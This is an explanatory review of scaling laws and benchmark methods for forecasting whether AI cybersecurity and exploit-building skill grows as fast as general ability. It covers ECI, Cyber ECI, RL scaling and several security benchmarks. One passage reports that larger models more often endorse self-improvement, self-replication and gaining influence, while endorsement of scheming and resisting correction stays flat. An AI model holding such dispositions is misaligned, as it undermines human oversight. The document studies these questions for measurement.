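Training a series of models for every new benchmark is expensive, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that other people had already trained. Compute alone predicts ability poorly across such models, because some developers get much more out of the same compute than others. They therefore looked for a measure of ability that all the models share.

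They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Models that score well on one of these tests tend to score well on the others. They reduced each model's scores to a few numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that differ most between models. The first number, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%.

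An observational scaling law then has two parts:

S = θ × log C + ν

score = 1/(1 + e^(−(β × S + α))).

S represents the model's general abilities. Within a family, S grows linearly with the logarithm of compute, but θ and ν differ between families, so one developer may need less compute than another to reach the same S. The second equation applies to every family and converts S into a score on the task of interest. It doesn't include C, so it also works for models whose developers don't disclose their compute.

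The researchers fitted the law to 47 weaker models, trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They included four tasks from the list of emergent abilities. With so many models, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves, and the law predicted them much better than training compute did. For the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers had to lower the compute cutoff to a quarter of its usual level because many models below the usual cutoff already had near-perfect scores.

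They also used results from weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many rounds. That forecast relied heavily on programming ability, which is relevant to security work. But the test used only one or two held-out models on each of two benchmarks. Stronger evidence comes from predictions the team published in May 2024, before the models used to test them came out. By September the team had tested 20 new models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the predictions for the emergent tasks held up.

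An observational law can show that one ability rises with others, but not what would happen if a developer changed only the training data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* includes pretraining compute as a variable. For each of six benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to the 98th-percentile score among post-trained models. The data cover about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026.

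At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro and 54% on hard mathematics problems. To test whether such curves hold for later models, the researchers fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, more than the intended 2% of new models scored above the curve.

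A second analysis compares models of the same size at the start and end of the period:

| Best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics problems | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

Better methods have made small models very good at mathematics, but larger models still have a clear advantage on knowledge. Some of the gain in both rows probably comes from training data, because newer models of a given size train on far more tokens. None of the six benchmarks tests security. Finding a known weakness may depend more on knowledge, and building an exploit more on reasoning, so the two skills could improve at different rates.

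### Scores after reinforcement learning

Models may have improved so quickly at mathematics because a program can check the answers, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, a far smaller share than Beam did.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted scores to the compute used in this stage alone:

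score = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how quickly the score approaches the ceiling. With R₀ = 30%, A = 60%, C_mid = 4,000 processor-hours and B = 1, the score would be 36% after 1,000 hours, 45% after 4,000, 54% after 16,000 and 58% after 64,000.

The study used more than 400,000 processor-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. In the largest test, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run and correctly predicted the score up to 100,000. Three identical smaller runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

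The ceiling depends heavily on the training method, unlike the floor in the Chinchilla equation. In one setup, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and outperformed it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Some methods performed better in short runs but worse in long ones.

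Khatri and colleagues measured most of this on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on other kinds of task. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They then fitted two curves to the first 200 training steps, the S-shaped curve above and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling.

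The two curves were almost identical over the first 200 steps. Over the next 150, which nearly doubled the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. An early fit may therefore be a poor guide to where the ceiling is. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

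### How pretraining affects reinforcement learning

Pretraining data still matters in models that go through a long reinforcement-learning stage. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the link in chess, where they could control all the training data and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning they derived the law

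score = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log C − log C_ref),

where L is the loss after pretraining, C is the reinforcement-learning compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at that reference amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

More pretraining data raises both f and g in this law. It raises f by lowering the loss, and a higher g means the model improves faster during reinforcement learning. The number of pretraining tokens affected g more than model size did. Pretraining loss predicted the puzzle scores better after a lot of reinforcement learning than before it. *Prescriptive Scaling* found a similar pattern for pretraining compute.

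The law also gives the best way to divide a total budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model did best to 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model did best. Starting reinforcement learning from a weakly pretrained model gave poor results. These shares may not apply to language models, but more pretraining seems to help reinforcement learning there too. Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and versions with more pretraining again reached higher scores and improved faster.

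Two models with the same parameters and pretraining data can have quite different skills, because reinforcement learning on one subject may help or harm performance on another. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. Adding code to the training problems improved Qwen's coding, but not its performance on every other task.

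The effect of reinforcement learning can also depend on how many attempts the model gets. It often raised the chance of success on the first attempt but lowered the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, both chances rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. Cheng's team found that the trained model used fewer strategies per question, though 13% of its answers used one that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original. An attacker who can try many times may therefore gain less from reinforcement learning than the first-attempt score suggests, or more if the original model almost never succeeded.

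## What "the same rate" means and how it can be measured

Whether security skill keeps pace with general ability depends on the unit of measurement. Four are in common use:

| Unit | Security keeps pace if | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error on security and general tests by the same factor | Controlled training runs |
| General ability | Each extra point of general ability comes with an extra point of security ability | Scores of many released models |
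| Months | The best security results and the best general results improve equally over the same period | Trends over time |
| Percentage points | Scores on security and general benchmarks rise by the same amount | Any two sets of scores |

These measures can give different answers. Suppose a developer spends a year improving post-training for hacking tasks and adds no pretraining compute. Security skill then rises quickly from month to month, though a scaling law relating it to pretraining compute may keep the same exponent. Or suppose security ability rises one for one with general ability in every general-purpose model, but some developers also release specialised hacking models that improve faster. The best security results then improve faster each month than the best general results, while the relationship between the two abilities in general-purpose models stays the same.

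A comparison of monthly rates also depends on which months it covers. Epoch AI finds that the best models gained about 6 points a year on its index of general ability until September 2024, and 14 points a year since then. That month saw the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Even if security ability had risen exactly in step with general ability, comparing a security trend that starts in late 2024 with a general trend that starts in 2023 would make security appear to be improving faster.

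The comparison also depends on the unit of measurement. According to Epoch AI, when the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year means that the time horizon grows exponentially, doubling about every four months. Security trends are often reported as doubling times, such as the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 4.7 months in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and these need to be converted before they can be compared with index points.

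### One improvement, three different gains

Percentage points are the easiest unit to find and the most misleading. The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's index of general ability, shows why. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

Here C is a model's capability and D is a benchmark's difficulty, though earlier sections used C for training compute and D for tokens. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope, a, sets how quickly the score changes around that point. The approach comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fit uses only benchmark scores and assumes nothing about training compute or release dates.

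The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The trend line for the best models passed 140 in November 2024 and 154 in November 2025.

Suppose a model improves by that year's worth of progress, from 140 to 154, and takes three benchmarks that all have a slope of 0.1:

| Difficulty | Score at 140 | Score at 154 | Gain in points | Successes multiplied by | Fall in failures |
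|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73.1% | 91.7% | 18.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 160 | 11.9% | 35.4% | 23.5 | 3.0 | 27% |
| 190 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2% |

The same improvement adds about 19, 24 or 2 points, depending on the benchmark. Progress looks fastest on the middle benchmark when measured in points, on the hardest when measured by the proportional growth in successes, and on the easiest when measured by the proportional fall in failures. The ratio of successes to failures rises by a factor of 4.1 on all three, but only because the benchmarks have the same slope.

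If the hardest benchmark were a security test and the middle one a general test, a reader would probably conclude that security was lagging. If ability rose by the same 14 points every year, the score on the hardest benchmark would go from 0.7% to 2.7%, 10%, 31%, 65% and 88%. The yearly gains would be 2, 7, 21, 34 and 24 percentage points, so progress on security would seem slow at first, then speed up, then slow down, even though ability rose steadily.

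Test scores can also hide a real difference in rates. If security ability rose by 28 points in the first year, twice as fast as general ability, the score on the hard security test would rise by only 9 points, while the score on the medium-difficulty general test would still rise by 24.

Real scores follow much the same pattern. Epoch AI lists results on three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (far harder problems).

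| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129 | – | 6% | 0% |
| o1-mini (high effort) | 137 | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 150 | – | 91% | 27% |

Between GPT-4o and o1-mini, the competition score rose by 41 points and the FrontierMath score by 1. Between o1-mini and GPT-5, the FrontierMath score rose by 26 points. FrontierMath was too hard to register the earlier progress, so the first comparison alone could wrongly suggest that advanced mathematics was falling behind.

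Scores on equally difficult benchmarks can also rise at different rates, because the benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch AI puts both WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, at a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises by 20 points on WeirdML and by 47 on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, or two and a half years at the recent pace, and about 13 points on ARC-AGI, or eleven months.

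A steep slope usually means that the questions are all about equally hard. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the trade-off in test design. Questions of similar difficulty measure ability precisely, but only over a narrow range. A wider mix of difficulties covers a wider range, but then few questions are informative about any one model, so the results are noisier.

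Security tests have already caused this kind of confusion. After Claude Mythos Preview was released, some people argued that it was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes this partly to tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Newer, harder tests of exploit building showed a gap between the two models.

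Showing that security skills lag behind or leap ahead of general capability therefore requires scores well away from both ends of the scale, and an estimate of each benchmark's difficulty and slope. It also requires assuming that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues call a simplification. For example, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9% on OTIS Mock AIME, while GPT-4.1 mini, with almost the same ECI, scored 45%. Ho and colleagues also found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, which they consider weak evidence that developers specialise. A developer's models could also do better or worse than predicted on security tasks.

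### Relative scaling laws

Controlled training runs avoid many of these problems, because researchers can compare loss instead of scores and can keep the training method fixed. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, divide the error on one test set by the error on another and ask how the ratio changes with compute. If each error follows a power law, E = A × F^(−β), where F is training compute, the ratio does too:

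G(F) = E_test/E_baseline = γ × F^(Δβ), where Δβ = β_baseline − β_test.

The constant γ is the ratio of the two values of A, and Δβ determines how the gap changes. If Δβ is negative, the test set improves faster than the baseline. If Δβ is zero, both improve at the same rate, however far apart they started.

The researchers trained 255 models, using 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for each. They trained 85 on each of three text collections: Common Pile (openly licensed text), DCLM (filtered web pages) and Nemotron-CC (web pages plus text rephrased by a model). At each level of compute, they used the model size with the lowest loss.

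For academic subjects, they used the MMLU exam questions. In the usual format, where the model picks a letter, compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss. Scoring the full text of each answer along with its letter raised this to 61% and hardly changed the best accuracy.

With Nemotron-CC, loss on science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 as compute rose a hundredfold, and loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to science loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03. These endpoints imply exponents of 0.098 for science and 0.146 for the humanities, so Δβ is −0.048. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the ratio by about 11%.

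Other subjects caught up as well. With Common Pile, the gaps between science and the other subject groups shrank from 16–29% to 5% or less. The humanities caught up most slowly with DCLM, where their gap narrowed from 21% to 12%.

English dialects did not converge in this way when Held and colleagues measured loss on samples of written English from different countries. Loss fell for every country, but the gap to American English narrowed for Canada, stayed about the same for Singapore, and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. In models trained on Common Pile, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a percentage point of each other. At 10²⁰ operations, Singaporean English was about 2% behind American English, and Nigerian English was about 5% behind.

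Across ten countries, the gap tended to close faster where more English speakers had been online when the samples were collected (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84). Held and colleagues say this supports the idea that the amount of similar text in the training data affects how fast a model improves, not just where it starts. If that also holds for exploit code, which is rare on the web, models could improve more slowly at it than at ordinary code. But ten dialects are a small sample, and the countries also differ in other ways that could affect the result.

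They then varied model size and training data separately. Larger models trained on the same number of tokens showed the same shifts between dialects. When a model of fixed size was trained on more tokens, loss fell almost equally for every dialect and the gaps stayed the same. More data and more parameters may therefore affect specialised skills differently even when they lower average loss by the same amount. The data test used a model with only 40 million parameters, so this result still needs to be tested in larger models.

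The third case study covers AI risk behaviours. It uses 154 sets of questions about whether a model agrees with statements reflecting, for example, a wish to gain influence or to resist correction. It measures the average probability that the model gives to the risky answer. With more compute, models became more likely to endorse self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence. Endorsement of scheming stayed almost flat, and endorsement of resisting correction stayed flat or fell, by up to 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

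These results are weaker than those for subjects and dialects. The averages all stayed within a few points of 50%, which is what a model would get by answering at random. Agreeing with a statement about self-replication is also very different from being able to self-replicate.

The equation has its own weakness, because it leaves out the floor that loss can't fall below. If the humanities law above held up to 10²⁴ operations, loss on humanities questions would be a third lower than loss on science questions, which is hard to believe. Leaving out the floor can also make equal rates look different. Suppose the floor is 0.5 for prose and 1.0 for exploit code, and the loss above the floor falls from 1.0 to 0.5 for both. Total loss falls from 1.5 to 1.0 for prose and from 2.0 to 1.5 for exploit code. The ratio of exploit-code loss to prose loss rises from 1.33 to 1.5, so the model seems to be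 learning exploit code more slowly, although the loss above the floor has halved for both.

The largest training runs used about 1/33,000 as much compute as Beam's pretraining. None of the models went through post-training, and none of the case studies measured security skill. But Held and colleagues released all 255 models, so anyone could repeat the analysis on security text. Models this small would almost certainly fail to build a working exploit, so the comparison would have to use loss on security text or knowledge questions.

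### The Cyber ECI

For frontier models, whose developers don't publish compute, the closest thing to a common scale is Epoch AI's Cyber ECI. The general index includes almost no security benchmarks, so the Cyber ECI takes three steps, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*:

1. Add 34 security benchmarks to the general ones, and fit the capability of every model and the difficulty and slope of every benchmark together.
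2. Keep the difficulties and slopes from that fit.
3. Estimate each model's capability again, using only its scores on security benchmarks.

A model with a Cyber ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on security tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, so it makes sense to compare the two scores for one model. But Epoch AI warns that its method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so comparing how fast the scores have risen over several years can't show long-run differences between domains.

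The reason lies in the equation. Ho and colleagues note that multiplying every slope by some number, and dividing every capability and difficulty by the same number, leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Something similar happens when one domain moves faster than the rest. Suppose general ability rises from 140 to 154 and there are two possible explanations for the scores on a security benchmark:

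| Explanation | Security ability | Slope | Difficulty | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security improves twice as fast | 140 to 168 | 0.1 | 160 | 12% | 69% |
| Security improves at the general pace | 140 to 154 | 0.2 | 150 | 12% | 69% |

Both explanations predict the same scores, as does anything between them. The joint fit gives each model a single capability value, which must also fit its general scores, so the result is close to the second explanation, with a steeper slope for the security benchmark. The last step keeps that slope, so the index does not show the faster improvement on security.

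A sudden jump by one model still shows up in its Cyber ECI, because all models share the same slopes. If a model does much better on security tests than its general scores suggest, no choice of slope can fit both it and the earlier models. In the first version of the index, from June 2026 and based on about fifteen benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a wide 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

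Another advantage of expressing a lead in months is that stretching the scale doesn't affect it. Stretching changes how many points separate two models, but not the date on which earlier models reached a given level. For the same reason, it doesn't affect gaps in months between groups of models, such as the six-to-seven-month lag for downloadable models that Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

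The index is also limited by its benchmarks. Epoch AI has to estimate the highest possible score on some of them. It used 95% for CyberGym, in which models try to crash programs with known flaws, because about 5% of the flaw descriptions were too vague. It suspects that the true maximum is even lower. Setting the maximum too high makes a saturated test look as if models could still improve on it, and can hide differences between the best models.

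Testing whether security ability has grown faster than general ability over several years requires a unit that doesn't come from the fit. One candidate is the time a human expert needs for a task, since hours can be compared across both fields.

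## Whether larger and generally stronger models score higher on security tests

Most of the evidence linking general ability to security skill comes from comparing released models. Larger and generally stronger models usually score higher on tests of security knowledge. The pattern is less clear on other security tests, and even a very strong correlation would not show that the two abilities grow at the same rate.

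### General ability and hazardous knowledge

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety actually measure general ability. They studied 27 base models, which had only been pretrained, and 26 chat models, which had also been post-trained. Within each group, they used principal component analysis to combine each model's results on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics into one ability score. They then used the Spearman correlation to compare the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test. The correlation is 100% when two rankings are identical, 0% when they are unrelated and −100% when one is the reverse of the other.

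One of the tests was WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone carry out an attack. Ren and colleagues wanted a higher score to mean a safer model, so they gave models lower scores for answering more questions correctly. The correlation of −88% on the cybersecurity questions would be +88% without this inversion, so more capable models tended to answer more of them correctly.

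| Test | What a higher score means | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Less hazardous knowledge | −88% | −86% |
| CyberSecEval 2, code suggestions | Safer code | −49% | −86% |
| CyberSecEval 2, exploits | Higher vulnerability detection rate | −38% | −50% |
| CyberSecEval 2, help with attacks | More safe responses | −20% | +40% |
| CyberSecEval 2, prompt injection | More attacks on the model fail | −17% | −19% |

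Hazardous cyber knowledge, as measured by WMDP, correlates very strongly with the ability score. Among chat models, its correlation was slightly higher than MMLU's 83%, even though MMLU was one of the 12 tests used to calculate that score.

Results on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta, are mixed partly because the tests measure different things. The test of help with attacks depends on whether a model is willing to answer, and developers train chat models to refuse such requests, which may be why the sign of the correlation differs between the two groups of models. The prompt injection test measures resistance to attack. Only the exploit test measures offensive skill, and its sign is hard to interpret. The metric is a detection rate, which would mean that more capable models did worse, but the study's general rule was to reverse scores where needed so that higher meant safer.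 Among chat models, the code row shows a strong link between greater capability and less secure code.

These results are dated. The strongest chat models in the study were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, and none of the tests required a model to carry out a long attack. The WMDP result is good evidence that security knowledge rose with general ability in models up to early 2024, but it isn't evidence that the same holds for exploit building or network attacks by current models.

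### What a dominant factor shows

A more recent study, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), seems to find an even stronger common factor within security itself. The researchers ran ten models on eight security benchmarks, with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions in total. The tasks include knowledge questions, rating the severity of software flaws and identifying attackers from reports, but no hacking. One component explained 95% of the variation in the scores. The researchers conclude that most of the tasks separate stronger models from weaker ones along a single axis.

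The component that explains 95% of the variation in scores may simply reflect that the same tasks are hard for every model. Berriche and colleagues arranged the scores in a table with 23 rows for the tasks and 10 columns for the models, and standardised each column. This would remove the differences in average score between models but leave the differences between tasks, which were huge. In the corrected results, every model scored at most 9% on one task that involves extracting attack techniques from text, and at least 85% on CyberMetric, a set of knowledge questions.

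The model rankings agreed much less. Two of the benchmarks each include a task on rating severity and a task on identifying attackers. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29 between the two severity tasks and 0.24 between the two attacker tasks. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten models, but they are far lower than they would be if a single ability determined the rankings.

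Much of the disagreement came from how the benchmarks were run and scored:

| Model and benchmark | What went wrong | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 on RedSage-Bench | The output stopped at the first line break, before the answer | 0% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5.4 on SecEval | The limit of five output tokens was below the provider's minimum, so every request failed | 0.3% | 81.4% |
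| Gemma-4 on a CTI-Bench task | The scoring program could read only 2 of 1,000 answers, both correct, and ignored the rest | 100% | 70.9% |

When Berriche and colleagues ran all eight benchmarks with consistent settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On MMLU's computer security questions, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, meaning that models ranked high in one tended to rank low in the other. That set has only 100 questions, but the correlation was also just 0.03 on SecEval, which has 2,189. Errors like these can hide a real link between general ability and security skill. For example, a researcher who accepted GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% would conclude that one of the strongest models in the study knew almost nothing about security.

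Benchmarks aren't interchangeable even when one real factor dominates their scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this with results from a public leaderboard. The main analysis covered 12 benchmarks, none of them on security, and 96 model configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and no second factor was large enough to count under a rule fixed before the analysis.

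Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks of professional and multi-step work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, while three separate factors explained 81%. This small improvement appeared only with linear prediction methods. Methods based on decision trees fitted the data less well and predicted better from the single average. A security benchmark could likewise follow general ability closely and still contain information that a general score misses, though nobody has run this test on security benchmarks.

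### Model size and certificate questions

*CyberCertBench* allows a more direct look at model size, because it includes several models from the same family. Its 437 certificate questions fall into four sets. Two sets cover networking and security products from Cisco and Fortinet. The other two cover industrial control systems, including the formal standard IEC 62443. Averaging each model's accuracy over the four sets gives:

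| Family | Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | 54%, 68% and 70% |
| Qwen3 | 8, 14, 32 and 235 billion | 61%, 70%, 70% and 71% |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12 and 27 billion | 45%, 55% and 55% |

Scores rise with size in each family and then level off. Two of the four question sets have only about 50 questions each, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The largest Qwen3 model is also a mixture-of-experts model with only 22 billion active parameters.

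Models of about the same size can differ more in score than small and large members of one family. The average was 54% for Llama 2 70B, 68% for Llama 3.1 70B and 73% for Qwen2 72B. Newer models aren't always better. Gemma 3 27B scored 55%, compared with 59% for Gemma 2 27B.

General ability also fails to predict some of the results. GPT-5 scores about 20 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's general index, but both averaged between 74% and 75% on the certificate questions. On the questions about Fortinet products, GPT-5 scored 53% and GPT-4o 58%, and no model exceeded 63%, so a ceiling effect can't fully explain the lack of improvement. These questions depend on details of particular products, and better reasoning doesn't let a model work out a setting that was missing from its training data.

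Accuracy on the hardest third of the questions on IEC 62443 barely rose with model size. The researchers suggest that larger models alone won't fix this, because formal standards are rare in training text. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose the hardest questions by how many of the same models got them wrong. This favours questions on which every model does badly, including any with a wrong answer key.

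### Size, data and generation

Released models differ in data, post-training and age as well as size, and these differences tend to go together. Among the base models in *Safetywashing*, rankings by general ability and by training compute had a correlation of 96.5%, and compute depends on both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens.

The dominant factor in benchmark results may partly reflect these differences. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the dominant factor in a large collection of leaderboard results appears to be a proxy for model size. In the newer results that Zhu analysed, release date alone explained about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the date trend cut the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no fall.

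A model's size can be a misleading guide to its test scores. Meta's Llama 2 70B has about nine times as many parameters as its Llama 3 8B, but by Meta's figures it trained on 2 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama 3 8B. By the 6ND formula, their training compute was similar, at 8.4 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Their chat versions had almost the same general ability score in *Safetywashing*, 1.21 and 1.10 on a scale where the models ranged from −7.6 to 4.9. On the certificate questions, Llama 2 70B and the slightly later Llama 3.1 8B both averaged 54%. Extra data seems to have made up for fewer parameters on both general and security tests, though one pair of models can't rule out that better data or post-training also contributed.

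### The claim that mid-sized models do best

*Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui et al., 2026) argues that security is an exception to the usual benefits of scale. Many security tasks require noticing something abnormal, such as a malformed web request. A larger model knows more about what normal input looks like, so it may silently correct the abnormality and lose the evidence of an attack. By this argument, medium-sized models would perform best, because smaller ones would miss attacks for lack of knowledge.

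In their theory, the security information that a model can use is U = K × R. K is how much the model knows about normal data, and R is the share of the security information in the input that survives inside the model. If ε is the chance that the model fails to restore the normal content, they derive

K ≥ (1 − B₁ − ε)/A₁ and R ≤ C₁ε + D₁,

where the other letters are constants. They multiply the two right-hand sides to approximate U, which gives a curve with a peak at an intermediate ε. But the first expression is a minimum and the second a maximum, so their product doesn't limit U in either direction. If K is at least 2 and R is at most 0.5, for example, U could be 0.2 or 5. Tan and colleagues also say that U = K × R is an assumption and not a result of their proofs. The limit on R needs a further assumption, that the model extracts its features only from the corrected input. A transformer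 has no separate correction stage that discards the original.

Their first experiment used the Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. They fed the models normal and malicious values from web requests and measured the distance between the average internal representations of each group. The distance fell as models grew, for all eight attack types tested. The comparison is well controlled, but it doesn't measure whether the models could detect attacks. Two groups can move closer together and remain just as easy to separate if each group also becomes more compact. The researchers also compared the same layer numbers across models, but a given layer comes earlier in the processing of larger Pythia models because they have more layers.

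The second experiment did use task scores. Tan and colleagues plotted 12 models' scores on one benchmark against their total parameters. The benchmark had 1,000 items, split equally among code, network traffic, system logs and records of AI agents' actions. As model size increased, scores rose, peaked and then gradually fell. The researchers fitted StarCore separately because its developers had fine-tuned it with a special kind of security data.

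The remaining evidence is a curve through a handful of models from different developers. If the largest ones had weaker post-training, or were mixture-of-experts models with few active parameters, scores would peak at mid-sized models even if size itself did no harm. Scores on the certificate questions show no such decline. The two best downloadable models there, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek v3, were also among the largest, with averages of 77% and 75%. Those questions test knowledge, however, so larger models could still be worse at spotting abnormal input. Testing that would require a detection task and a single family of models with the same training data. Without such a test, the claim that mid-sized models are best at security has little support.

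### Why a high correlation doesn't mean equal rates

Correlations describe whether models come in the same order on two tests, and not how far apart they are. Suppose three models have the following abilities, all on the same scale:

| Model | General ability | Security skill A | Security skill B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Second | 140 | 132 | 150 |
| Third | 150 | 134 | 170 |

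Both security skills correlate perfectly with general ability, but for each point of general ability, skill A rises by 0.2 points and skill B by 2.

A different type of correlation wouldn't solve this. The ordinary Pearson correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks, is also 100% for both skills. Factor analysis usually has the same limitation. Ren and colleagues rescaled every benchmark to the same average and spread before looking for common factors, and so did Zhu. Rescaling lets researchers combine tests with different units, but it removes differences in how much each test's scores changed.

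A correlation does not measure how large a difference is. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of about −50% between general ability and scores on MACHIAVELLI, a test of harmful behaviour in text-based games, even though the scores hardly differed between models. Zhu's example is a price index for AI services that uses benchmark scores to adjust for quality. Leaving out benchmarks that models might have seen in training barely changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings, but it changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of about 1.6.

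A low correlation between general capability and security scores is weak evidence that security skill is growing slowly. Scoring errors can lower the correlation by changing how models rank, and so can a test on which nearly every model scores close to the maximum. Comparing how fast the two abilities grow requires measuring their gains on a common scale, which relative scaling laws can provide for small models trained under controlled conditions.

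## How fast offensive skill has grown compared with software skill

For frontier models, the evidence on growth rates comes from trends over time, with tasks measured by how long they take a human expert.

### From task times to a doubling time

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the method for software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

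Estimating how fast horizons grow takes three steps. First, people with relevant expertise attempt a set of tasks, and researchers record how long each task takes them. Second, a model attempts the same tasks, and researchers fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^a).

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon and a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of t as the difficulty and the logarithm of h as the capability. If h is 60 minutes and a is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, a 50% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If a were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be an hour but the 80% horizon would be under 4 minutes.

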